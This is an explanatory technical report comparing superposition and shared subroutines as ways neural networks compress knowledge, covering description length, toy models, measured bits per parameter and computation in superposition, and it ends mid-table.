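# Superposition and shared subroutines as two ways neural networks compress knowledge

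## What it means for a network to compress what it knows

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the function gives good outputs on a set of examples. The designers fix the number of weights before training. The data may contain far more information than those weights can record item by item, so a network that still performs well on it has, in some sense, compressed what it learned.

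Researchers use "compression" for two different things. In superposition, a network represents more properties of its input than a layer has dimensions, by letting the representations overlap. In a shared subroutine, one mechanism in the weights does the same job for many different inputs. The two are easy to confuse because both let a small network do work that seems to require a larger one. But a shared subroutine that captures a rule behind the facts may well also work on new cases, whereas packing a million unrelated facts into a small space doesn't help the network with the next one.

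### The parts of a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, which takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The transformer keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Every layer takes its input from this stream and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because the layers pass information to one another through it and it does no processing itself.

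A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention heads move information between positions. In "Mary put down her cup", for example, a head can carry information about Mary to the position of "her". The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of weights to get one value per neuron, applies a simple nonlinear function to each value, often one that turns negative values into zero, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream. Much of a model's recall of facts seems to happen in the MLPs, though attention layers can store facts too.

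The distinction between weights and activations matters throughout this report. Weights stay the same for every input once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes anew for each input. For example, what a model has learned about the capital of France is always stored in its weights, but it appears in the activations only when the text makes it relevant.

The width of an activation vector is its number of dimensions. The residual stream's width ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, but far more neurons pass information through it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers have about as many neurons as the earlier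 ones.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French". The usual working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The activation vector is then roughly a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present, and projecting the vector onto a direction gives an estimate of that strength. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. It also describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Individual neurons in these models often respond to several unrelated properties, as superposition would predict, but that can also happen in a network with enough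 dimensions to give every feature its own.

Researchers have no list of a model's features, so they estimate one with a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions. A penalty during training keeps all but a few dictionary entries at zero for any given input. Each entry, or dictionary latent, is an estimate of one feature. These estimates are not very stable. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the latents match.

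A transcoder learns to use a sparse set of latents to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so the latents describe the computation the layer performs as well as the activations that pass through it.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts, with their connections, that causes a given behaviour. The standard example is a pair of attention heads that together continue repeated text. If "Marta Kowalski" appears early in a document and "Marta" appears again later, the heads find the earlier occurrence and raise the probability of "Kowalski". Researchers check that they have found the parts responsible by intervening on them, for instance by switching them off, and seeing whether the behaviour goes away.

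### Description length

Features and circuits describe what is inside a network, and information theory measures how much information it contains in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The description length of a function or a dataset is the number of bits needed to specify it.

The number of bits needed to describe something can depend heavily on the method of description, as a times table shows. The table for the numbers 1 to 100 has 10,000 entries, none larger than 10,000, so each fits in 14 bits and the whole table takes 140,000 bits. A short program for long multiplication might take 2,000 bits, and it generates every entry. A 1,000 by 1,000 table takes 20 million bits to write out, while the program stays the same length. But a 12 by 12 table has only 144 entries of 8 bits each, or 1,152 bits, which is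 shorter than the program. A rule takes a fixed number of bits, so it saves space only when it covers enough cases.

The list is a lookup table, which from here on means a mechanism that stores each answer separately instead of deriving it from a rule. The program is a general algorithm, a procedure that gives correct answers for a whole class of inputs, including ones that were not in the training data.

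The statistical theory behind the example is the minimum description length principle, which identifies learning with compression. Any regularity in data allows a shorter description, according to Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. The string "0001" repeated 2,500 times is 10,000 bits long, and a one-line program prints it. The record of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Most real data falls somewhere between, so the principle, in its simplest version, adds two lengths and looks for the hypothesis with the smallest total:

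L(hypothesis) + L(data, given the hypothesis)

Suppose a printer has put ten errors into the 100 by 100 table. The multiplication program still gives every other entry, and recording each error takes 14 bits for its place and 14 for the wrong number, which brings the total to 2,280 bits. If random numbers had replaced the products, the program would be useless and the table would take 140,000 bits again.

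### Width, neurons and stored bits

"Compression" in a network can mean saving any of three resources. The first is activation width, the number of dimensions available for representing features at a given point. The second is the number of neurons used to compute with those features. The third is the number of bits the weights have to store, which is the description length of what the network has learned.

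In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) count seven quantities that the literature calls "capacity", each constraining something different. They note that width alone doesn't limit how many bits an activation vector can carry, because a single number of unlimited precision could encode a library. Setting a limit also requires an assumption about precision. If each of 512 dimensions can take 16 distinguishable values, or 4 bits, one activation vector carries at most 512 × 4 = 2,048 bits.

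The thesis to be tested is that superposition saves width and neurons, while a shared subroutine saves stored bits.

The case for the superposition half is fairly simple. Take an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons on a stream of width 512. Its two matrices hold about 2.1 million weights, and suppose that they store a million bits of unrelated facts. If the facts can share neurons, half the neurons may be enough, and the layer shrinks to about 1.05 million weights. There are still a million bits to store. They now sit twice as densely, at nearly one bit per weight where there had been half a bit, and none of the facts has become derivable from any other. (Sharing neurons in this way is computation in superposition, which asks more of a network than representing features in superposition does.)

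*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) gives a worked example of a shared subroutine. It uses two-hop questions, which need two stored facts in sequence, such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" With N people and R kinds of relation, a lookup table of every two-hop answer takes N × R² × log₂ N bits. A function that stores each person's immediate relations takes only N × R × log₂ N bits, smaller by a factor of R, and can answer every two-hop question by being applied twice. For 1,000 people and 17 relations, the table takes about 2.9 million bits and the reused function about 170,000.

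A transformer's design limits how it can reuse a function. Grünwald stresses that a description is always relative to a language, and an ordinary programming language lets a program call the same function any number of times. A transformer, however, runs its layers once, in order. By the time the first lookup has produced Bob's mother, the network may already have passed the layers that did the lookup, and Johnston and colleagues argue that it may then need a second copy of the facts in later layers. A function with a short description in a programming language can therefore have a longer one in a transformer's weights, so the saving from reuse has to be measured in the network itself.

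### Counting the bits in a trained network

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, devised a way to measure this. They invented people and gave each a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Specifying one of 100 majors takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and specifying one of 67,200 birth dates takes about 16. With the remaining attributes and a choice of pronoun, describing each person takes about 47.6 bits, excluding the name. The biographies also mention a working city, which adds no bits because the employer determines it.

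They then turned the facts into short English biographies with varied wording. They trained transformers, mostly with the GPT-2 architecture, from scratch on these biographies until each fact had appeared 1,000 times.

We can measure how much information a network has stored from its outputs alone. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token. If it gives the right answer probability p, someone with access to the model would still need −log₂ p bits to pin that answer down. If the model gives the right major a probability of 1, no bits remain, so it has stored all 6.6. At a probability of 1/2, one bit remains, so it has stored 5.6. At 1/100, it is guessing blindly and has stored none. The number of remaining bits is the model's loss. Allen-Zhu and Li add it up only over the tokens that spell out names and attribute values, since predicting the stock phrases around them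 doesn't require knowing anything about the person.

For N people and a network with P weights, and with both losses in bits per person, the result is

bits per parameter = N × [(27.3 − name loss) + (47.6 − value loss)] / P

where 27.3 is log₂ of the 160 million names available. Even a perfect model has a name loss of log₂ N, because nothing in the data determines whose biography comes next.

The networks stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Across networks from 1 million to half a billion weights, the best ratios reached at least 2 and none went above 2.3. Where the data called for no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the networks learned nearly all of it. Removing the MLP layers did not change the ceiling, given the full 1,000 exposures. Rounding the finished weights from 16 bits to 8 did not reduce the stored knowledge, which was then a quarter of what 8-bit weights could physically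 hold. Rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. The networks could also use what they had stored. After further training on questions about half of the people, they could answer most such questions about the other half, though networks right at the ceiling lost some accuracy.

Random facts are suited to measuring how much a network can store when an algorithm wouldn't help. No rule connects the facts, so their shortest description is roughly the list itself.

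The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from a 2024 result for one kind of data and training, and later work has found different values. Johnston and colleagues got about 1.6 on single-fact questions, after earlier runs with other settings had given about 2. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 with random strings, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 as the plausible range. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for small transformers trained on random labels. A few bits per parameter is a safe summary, but a more precise figure depends on the set-up.

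### Dropping information

A network that lacks room can pack information more tightly, reuse a mechanism, or drop some of the information. In Allen-Zhu and Li's dataset, the facts about a million people, including their names, amount to about 55 million bits. A network with 10 million weights that stores at most 2.3 bits per weight can hold 23 million bits, so it must lose more than half of the information.

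What a network leaves out depends partly on its training data. Networks that saw each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter, half the usual density. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li drew seven-eighths of the training text from biographies of a further 100 million people, most of whom came up less than once. With 100 exposures to each useful fact in the remaining eighth, the networks' capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful biographies reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Much of the loss probably reflects how fast the networks learn rather than how much they can hold, since it shrank to a factor of 1.3 with 1,000 exposures.

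Networks drop features too. In the small trained models that Shi and colleagues review, some features have their own dimension, others share dimensions, and the rest are not represented, depending on how important each feature is and how rarely it occurs.

A network's size alone doesn't show how well it compresses what it knows, because a network can shrink just by dropping half its facts. Grünwald's two-part sum accounts for the dropped facts by adding the length of the hypothesis, here the network, to the length of the data given the hypothesis. If the facts are random, every bit missing from the first length is added to the second, so the total is no shorter.

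## Superposition: storing more features than dimensions

A trade-off determines whether a feature gets its own dimension, shares one or is dropped, and a very small network is enough to show it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a network whose only task is to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions than there are features, then recover the list. Because they invented the features, they could check every one, which nobody can yet do for a language model.

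### The toy model

Each input is a list f of d numbers, one per feature. The features are sparse, meaning that each is zero (inactive) on most inputs, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Many properties of text are also sparse. For example, hardly any words refer to Martin Luther King. A feature can be much narrower still, such as a single memorized training example.

The network multiplies f by a matrix W to get a hidden vector, h = Wf, which has only m numbers, with m smaller than d. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction for feature i, so h is the usual sum of scaled feature directions. The network then reads the features back with the same matrix:

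f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every feature direction. The bias b adds a constant to each result, and the ReLU (rectified linear unit) turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, averaged over inputs:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depends on how sparse the features are. If they are active on every input, the trained network gives perpendicular directions to the two most important features and drops the other three. If each is inactive 80% of the time, the network keeps four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network is purely linear and keeps only the m most important features, where m is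 the number of dimensions, however sparse the features are.

### Why sparsity makes overlap pay

Reading feature i from the hidden vector gives

wᵢ·h = |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

The first term is the feature itself. The second is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with wᵢ. It disappears only if all the directions are perpendicular, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

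For the linear network, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as the sum of two competing terms:

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wⱼ·wᵢ)²

The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. Sparsity doesn't change the balance between the two terms here, because making a feature active half as often halves both its benefit and the interference it causes.

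The ReLU changes the second term. Suppose that only feature j is active, so the reading for every other feature should be zero. If wᵢ·wⱼ is negative, the reading for feature i is negative too, and the ReLU sets it to zero. If the overlap is slightly positive, say 0.1, a bias of −0.1 brings the reading back to zero. The bias also lowers the active feature's reading by 0.1. The network can compensate by lengthening all its directions a little, which restores the reading for a feature at full strength. Weaker features still get readings that are too low, and any below 0.1 get a reading of zero.

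So overlap does little or no harm as long as only one feature is active at a time. It does harm when several overlapping features are active together, but as features become sparser, such inputs become rare much faster than the features themselves do. If features are independent, halving how often each one is active halves the value of storing it, but any two of them are then active together only a quarter as often.

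### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case stores two features in one hidden number, h. Each feature is 1 when active and 0 otherwise, and each is independently active 5% of the time. The features have opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂. The network reads out the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

| f₁ | f₂ | Share of inputs | h | Readout | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
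| 0 | 0 | 90.25% | 0 | 0, 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 4.75% | 1 | 1, 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 4.75% | −1 | 0, 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25% | 0 | 0, 0 | no |

The code fails on one input in 400, when both features are active and cancel out. Shi and colleagues compare it with giving the only dimension to one feature and reading the other as zero. Dropping a feature this way gives an average squared error of p, the probability that it is active, or 0.05. Sharing the dimension gives an error of 2p², or 0.005, because both features are read wrongly when both are active. Always guessing the dropped feature's average value, 0.05, instead of zero would reduce the error from dropping it only to 0.0475.

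The usual score for a readout is R², the share of a feature's variance that the readout accounts for. For the ReLU readout,

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

which is about 0.95 when p is 5% and 0.99 when p is 1%. It approaches 1 as the features get sparser. The best linear readout scores 1/2 at every p, because half the variance of h comes from the other feature. At 5% that readout predicts f₁ as 0.05 + h/2. It gives 0.55 when the first feature is active, and −0.45, where the right answer is 0, when the second one is. This matters in practice because researchers often test for a feature by fitting a linear readout to a network's activations. A mediocre score on such a test doesn't show that the feature is missing, since a later layer with a nonlinearity might recover it almost perfectly.

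Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size while varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. Depending on these values, the network dropped the second feature, represented both features in the same dimension, or used the dimension for the second feature alone. The boundaries between these three outcomes were sharp.

Larger arrangements have the same weakness as the smallest. Three directions at 120 degrees in a plane each have a dot product of −1/2 with the others, so the ReLU readout is exact whenever only one feature is active. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and h is zero. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. With red, green and blue as the three directions, a dark red gets the same vector as a medium salmon that contains a lot of all three, so no readout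 can tell them apart. Allowing at most two primaries at once removes the ambiguity, but the ReLU readout still doesn't recover the two strengths correctly. With zero bias, red and green at full strength each read 1/2, and a green less than half as strong as the red reads 0.

### Who gets how much of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat dimensions as a budget. They define the capacity of a feature as

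Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a dropped feature has 0. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the 120-degree arrangement each feature has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and in a regular pentagon 2/5. The capacities of all the features can never add up to more than the width. Three features at 2/3 and five at 2/5 both come to exactly 2, the number of dimensions in a plane.

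Elhage and colleagues had defined the same quantity under the name "feature dimensionality". When they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per represented feature stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, because the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Capacity describes this geometry, but it doesn't measure how accurately a readout recovers a feature or whether the rest of the network uses it.

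A marginal argument predicts the three outcomes seen in the trained networks, where a feature gets a dimension to itself, shares dimensions with other features, or gets no capacity. If moving a small increment of capacity from one feature to another would reduce the loss, the allocation isn't optimal. At the optimum, therefore, an extra increment would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets its own dimension if an extra increment would reduce the loss by more than this, even when the feature already has a full dimension. A feature gets no capacity if even its first increment would reduce the loss by less.

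Features share dimensions only when returns diminish, meaning that giving a feature the first half of a dimension helps the model more than giving it the second half. Scherlis and colleagues show when this happens in a toy model that has to output a weighted sum of the squares of its features. It depends on kurtosis, which measures how much of a variable's variation comes from rare, large values. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and 36 for a feature that is active 5% of the time, with values spread evenly around zero. At a kurtosis of 36, a feature gets a whole dimension if its importance is above a certain threshold, nothing if its importance is below about 6% of that threshold, and part of a dimension in between. If such features are active more than 60% of the time, kurtosis falls below 3 and the best allocation gives each feature either a whole dimension or none. The exact thresholds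 are specific to this model, but networks with other nonlinearities showed the same general pattern.

Which features overlap also depends on how often they occur together. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, and features that never did tended to get opposite ones. Two features can therefore overlap because they rarely occur together, so the overlap isn't evidence that they have anything in common. If two features do occur together and the network has room for only one, it instead stores their sum as a single feature and drops the difference between them. In this case, superposition is replaced by ordinary compression, which exploits a regularity in the data.

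### Why nearly perpendicular directions are plentiful

A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions that are exactly perpendicular to each other. If any two directions can overlap slightly, the number that fits grows exponentially with m.

Picking directions at random shows why so many nearly perpendicular directions fit in m dimensions. The dot product of two random directions of length 1 is a sum of m small terms, some positive and some negative, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is 1/√m, and the chance that its absolute value exceeds a tolerance ε is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). N directions form about N²/2 pairs. If N is below e^(mε²/4), the expected number of pairs over the tolerance is less than one, so some choice of N directions has none. With a tolerance of 0.3, which keeps every pair within about 17 degrees of perpendicular, this guarantees roughly 100,000 directions at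 a width of 512. Doubling the width to 1,024 squares that number, to roughly 10 billion.

Interference limits how many of these directions a network can use at once. When k features are active, the reading of any other feature picks up k small overlaps, which add up to noise of about √(k/m), where m is the width. At a width of 1,024, the noise is about 0.1 for ten active features and 0.3 for a hundred, and with millions of inactive features, some will get far more than the typical amount. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove how many active features the ReLU readout can identify when each feature is either on or off. If the active features are a random selection, the number is on the order of m/log d for suitably spread directions, where d is the total number of features. If the readout has to work for every possible selection, the number is on the order of √m, even for the best-spread directions.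 For a million features at a width of 1,024, these limits are about 74 and 32, ignoring constant factors.

According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that must read out any k active features needs a width that grows almost as k². A procedure that searches for the sparsest list of features consistent with h needs a width of only about k log(d/k), given suitable directions. The second figure comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Elhage and colleagues use the matching lower bound to put an upper limit on how much superposition their toy model can achieve.

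This limit makes the exponential count much less significant. If every feature is active with a fixed probability p, the number active at once, k, is about pd, so it grows with the total number of features. The required width is then proportional to d × p log(1/p), which means the number of features grows only in proportion to the width. In training, doubling the hidden dimensions of the toy model likewise doubled the number of features it learned. Sparsity still helps a great deal. By this formula, a network of a given width can store about 20 times as many features if each is active 0.1% of the time rather than 5%.

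Exponential growth requires k to stay fixed as the number of features grows. This seems plausible for some features of language, since a network can learn about more people without each sentence mentioning more of them. But it is an assumption about the data and doesn't follow from the geometry alone.

### What superposition does not save

Suppose each of a million features is either on or off, and 100 are on. Specifying which k of d features are on takes about k log₂(d/k) bits, here 100 × log₂ 10,000, or about 1,330. The exact count is nearer 1,470, since the formula leaves out a smaller term. With one dimension per feature, the activation vector would have a million entries, of which 999,900 are zero, but it would contain no more information than a list of the 100 active features. Superposition removes the empty entries while keeping the roughly 1,470 bits of information.

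The features also have to fit within the vector's information capacity. At 4 bits per dimension, a vector of width 512 holds at most 2,048 bits, whether the network reads it along 512 directions or a million, because rearranging the directions only changes which set of features each state of the vector represents. A ReLU readout may fail to recover the features even when they fit within this limit, but no readout can recover more than 2,048 bits.

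The exponential number of directions seems less surprising considering how few bits it takes to identify one of them. Identifying one item among 10 billion takes only about 33 bits, and a vector with 1,024 dimensions can hold far more than that.

The two-feature example works for the same reason. Two independent features, each active 5% of the time, contain only 0.573 bits because nearly always neither is active. The hidden number h carries 0.548 of those bits, and the other 0.025 are lost because h doesn't distinguish "both active" from "neither active". If each feature were active half the time, the pair would contain 2 bits. A number with three possible values can hold at most 1.58 bits, so no readout could reliably recover both features.

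The bits discussed so far are in the activations, but superposition doesn't reduce what the weights have to store either. Each feature added to the toy network needs its own column of m weights in W, so a million features at a width of 512 take 512 million weights. The features are independent by construction, so no column can be derived from the others. This supports the superposition half of the thesis, at least for storage. Computing with packed features places further requirements on width.

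### Evidence from language models

The evidence for superposition is less direct in language models than in the toy model. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) look for evidence in how loss falls as models get wider.

The experiments used a version of the toy model with 10,240 features of unequal frequency and widths from 8 to 1,024. The amount of superposition was controlled by changing weight decay, a training term that normally pulls weights towards zero. Networks trained with ordinary weight decay had little superposition and kept roughly as many features as they had dimensions. Their loss was close to the total frequency of the features they dropped, so the effect of extra width depended on how common the features it added were. Reversing the term, so that it pushed every feature direction towards length 1, produced networks that represented all the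 features with overlaps.

In the second kind of network, the loss fell roughly as 1/m. The error that one feature causes in another's reading is proportional to their dot product. The loss depends on the square of that error, and squared dot products between well-spread directions average about 1/m. Fitting the loss to 1/m^α gave exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different patterns of feature frequency. The exponent rose clearly above 1 only when a few features were much more common than the rest.

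Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They looked at the output head, the final matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of its last activation vector with that token's row. Treating each token as a feature, they found that every row had substantial length and that the average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, with a lot of scatter. Token frequencies were also in the range where the toy model predicts an exponent of 1.

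They fitted the models' loss on four text datasets with

L = C/m^α + a constant

allowing a different constant for each combination of model family and dataset. The constant covers whatever width can't fix, including the unpredictability of language itself. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, which means that doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on it. From the published scaling law of another family, Chinchilla, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

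The agreement is good, but the output head was bound to show some superposition. These models have vocabularies of 50,000 tokens or more and widths of at most several thousand, and a model that can output any token needs a usable row for each, so the rows must overlap. Random directions would also have squared overlaps averaging 1/m. These measurements don't show how a middle layer represents more abstract features, such as "this text is in French".

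The loss exponent is more informative, because it didn't have to come out near 1. But it is still a correlation across models that differ in more than width. Liu and colleagues note that they did not model the losses the transformer layers must add, and suggest that these may shrink at a similar rate because designers increase depth along with width. Shi and colleagues accept that the fit supports a connection with superposition but regard the mechanism as unproven. A stronger test would change width or feature statistics on purpose and check whether the measured interference predicts the change in loss.

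The bigger difficulty in working out what superposition saves is that wider models also have more parameters. In the four families, the number of parameters grows roughly as the width to the power 2.5, so doubling the width multiplies the parameters by nearly six. A wider model has less interference but can also store several times as many bits, and a curve of loss against width can't separate the two effects.

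## Running many separate computations on shared neurons

The toy model of superposition only had to reconstruct its input features. Its hidden layer was narrow, but its output layer had a separate ReLU for each feature, so no two features shared a nonlinear unit. An MLP layer's task in a transformer is harder because it must use features from the residual stream to compute new ones, possibly more than it has neurons.

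The simplest new feature to compute is the AND of two existing ones. Suppose one feature is active when a text is in French and another when it is a contract. A third feature, "French contract", should be active only when both are. No linear readout can compute it, because a weighted sum that gives 0 when neither or only one feature is active also gives 0 when both are. If each feature is either 0 or 1, a neuron can compute it as ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), which is 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise. But this takes one neuron per AND, so computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons.

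Storing all those results would be easy. If three features are active at once, only three of the 499,500 ANDs are true, so a narrow vector can represent the results in superposition. The difficulty is computing them with a limited number of neurons.

### Computing every AND at once

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) construct a layer that computes the AND of every pair of features, using far fewer neurons than there are pairs. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features with weights of 1 and give it a bias of −1. A neuron's output is the number of its active inputs minus one, or zero if none are active. To read the AND of two features, they average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both.

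Take 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and let each neuron connect to each feature with a probability of 5%. An average pair then has 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 neurons in common. If three features are active, the expected readings are:

| Active features in the pair | Other active features | Average reading | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |
| one | 2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| neither | 3 | 0.007 | 0 |

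When both features in the pair are active, all 25 neurons output at least 1, and a few output 2 because they are also connected to the third active feature. When only one is active, a neuron outputs zero unless it is also connected to one of the other two active features, with a 5% chance for each. When neither is active, a neuron outputs zero unless it is connected to at least two of the three active features. A threshold at 1/2 therefore gives the right answer for nearly every pair, using about a fiftieth of the neurons that the one-per-pair method needs.

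The construction depends on sparsity, as storage does. If 20 features were active instead of three, the average reading for a pair with one active member would be 0.95, which is useless.

Some pairs will have fewer than 25 neurons in common, so their readings will be noisier. To guarantee a small error for every pair, Hänni and colleagues set the connection probability to log² d/√m, where d is the number of features and m the number of neurons. For a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons needed to keep the error below ε then grows only as log⁸ d/ε². This growth rate is little help at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ d is about 25 billion for a million features. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.5 trillion neurons, ignoring constant factors, whereas one neuron per pair would need only half a trillion.

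In a real network, the input features would usually be in superposition too. The layer can first read each feature along its own direction and then apply the random connections. Both steps are linear, so a single matrix can do both. Interference in the first step raises the required width to roughly √d, which is still far below the number of pairs. In a deeper network, errors also build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers that restore a cleaner version of the features. This lets a network of width m emulate Boolean circuits with about m^1.5 gates per layer.

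They also prove that all the pairwise ANDs are readable from an untrained layer with random weights, if it is wide enough. The readout adds the neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts those whose weights have opposite signs. This is a problem for interpretability research because a linear readout can find "French contract" in a model's activations even if the model never learned that feature and later layers don't use it.

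### The cost of choosing what to compute

The weights of the universal-AND layer contain very little information. The connections can be random, so a short program with a random seed could generate them. But a network trained on data usually needs only some combinations of features, so its weights have to record which ones.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) work out how large a network this requires. In their main task, a network computes an ordered list of d′ ANDs, each for a specified pair of the d input features. The same architecture must be able to compute every possible list, with only the parameters changing between lists. Different lists need different parameters, so there must be at least as many parameter settings as lists.

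With 1,000 features and 1,000 outputs, there are about 499,500¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of ANDs. The parameters must therefore hold about 18,900 bits, or about 19 for each AND, to pick one pair of features out of 499,500. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the total falls to about 10,400 bits.

In general, the parameters need on the order of d′ log d′ bits, even if the network gets a fixed share of the inputs wrong, as long as that share is below one half. Shi and colleagues point out that this share is measured only over inputs in which exactly the two features of a listed pair are active. Most inputs with two active features may contain no listed pair, so a network that always answered "no" could have a low error rate over all such inputs without learning anything about the list.

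Representing the d′ outputs takes far fewer dimensions than computing them. If only a few are active at a time, a constant multiple of log d′ dimensions, written O(log d′), is enough to represent them. Computing them takes a width of at least the order of √(d′ log d′), assuming a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, because a layer of width m has about m² weights. A layer with m neurons can therefore represent exponentially many features but compute only about m²/log m features of its designer's choosing.

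Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit, with O(√d′ log d′) neurons. It assigns each output a random set of neurons, called a channel, and sends both of that output's inputs there. The inputs are added together, and a bias of −1 leaves 1 if both are active and 0 if only one is. Further steps average over each channel and remove the noise from overlapping channels, so the outputs are exact and another network of the same kind can use them as inputs. Features that feed many outputs would take up too many channels, so they get a code of their own, as in the universal-AND layer. This version allows two active features at a time, and the extra resources needed to allow more grow exponentially with their number.

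The lower bound applies to the whole family of lists, and a single specialised function can need far fewer neurons. The universal-AND layer, for example, has about d²/2 outputs, so applying the bound to it would require more than d neurons. About √d are enough, even when the inputs are in superposition, because there is only one "all pairs" function and the weights don't have to record a choice. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) has a similar result for conjunctions of any fixed number of features. When a layer is wide enough relative to the number of active features, it can handle as many input features when reliably computing conjunctions as when only recovering the features, to first order in the exponent. The gap between storing and computing therefore depends heavily on how arbitrary the required functions are.

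The same counting argument applies to Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, which are an extreme case. The channels let different functions share neurons, but they don't reduce the number of functions that the weights have to specify.

### Packing whole circuits into one network

The same method works for computations larger than an AND. It can run T small circuits that do unrelated jobs on one host MLP. Each circuit is itself an MLP with d neurons per layer (d earlier stood for a number of features). The host has D neurons per layer and as many layers as each circuit. D is smaller than T × d, so the circuits can't all have their own neurons. At most z circuits are active on any input, and the others should stay at zero.

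In the packed network, several host neurons hold copies of each circuit neuron's value. Neurons in the same circuit never share a host neuron, and neurons from two different circuits share at most one. Averaging the copies recovers the original value, plus some error from other circuits that use the same host neurons. The host's weight matrix is the sum of all the circuits' weights, with each circuit's weights spread over the host neurons assigned to it. The assignments change from layer to layer so that the same circuits don't keep sharing host neurons.

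Interference builds up in two steps. In the first layer, the active circuits leak into inactive ones that share their neurons. The typical size of this leak, relative to the signal, is √(zd/D). In the next layer, some of it flows back into the active circuits as noise. An inactive circuit has activations near zero, but its weights are still in the matrix and can pass noise on. All T circuits therefore contribute, including those with no role in the current input, and the noise in an active circuit comes to about

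√(zTd²/D²)

It also grows in proportion to the square root of the number of layers. Stored features don't have this problem, because an inactive feature adds nothing to the activation vector.

For every active circuit to stay readable on every input, the number of circuits can be at most on the order of

T_max ≈ D²/(z²d²)

up to logarithmic factors. An earlier version of this calculation underestimated how errors grow over several layers. The corrected version requires each circuit to tolerate small disturbances while it is inactive, so that the ReLUs can remove most of the leaked noise before it spreads.

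Suppose the host has 4,096 neurons per layer, each circuit has 8, and 4 circuits are active at a time. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the formula gives 4,096²/(4² × 8²) = 16,384 circuits. The table compares this with giving each circuit its own neurons.

| | Dedicated neurons | Packed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of circuits | 512 | 16,384 |
| Circuit weights per layer | 32,768 | 1,048,576 |
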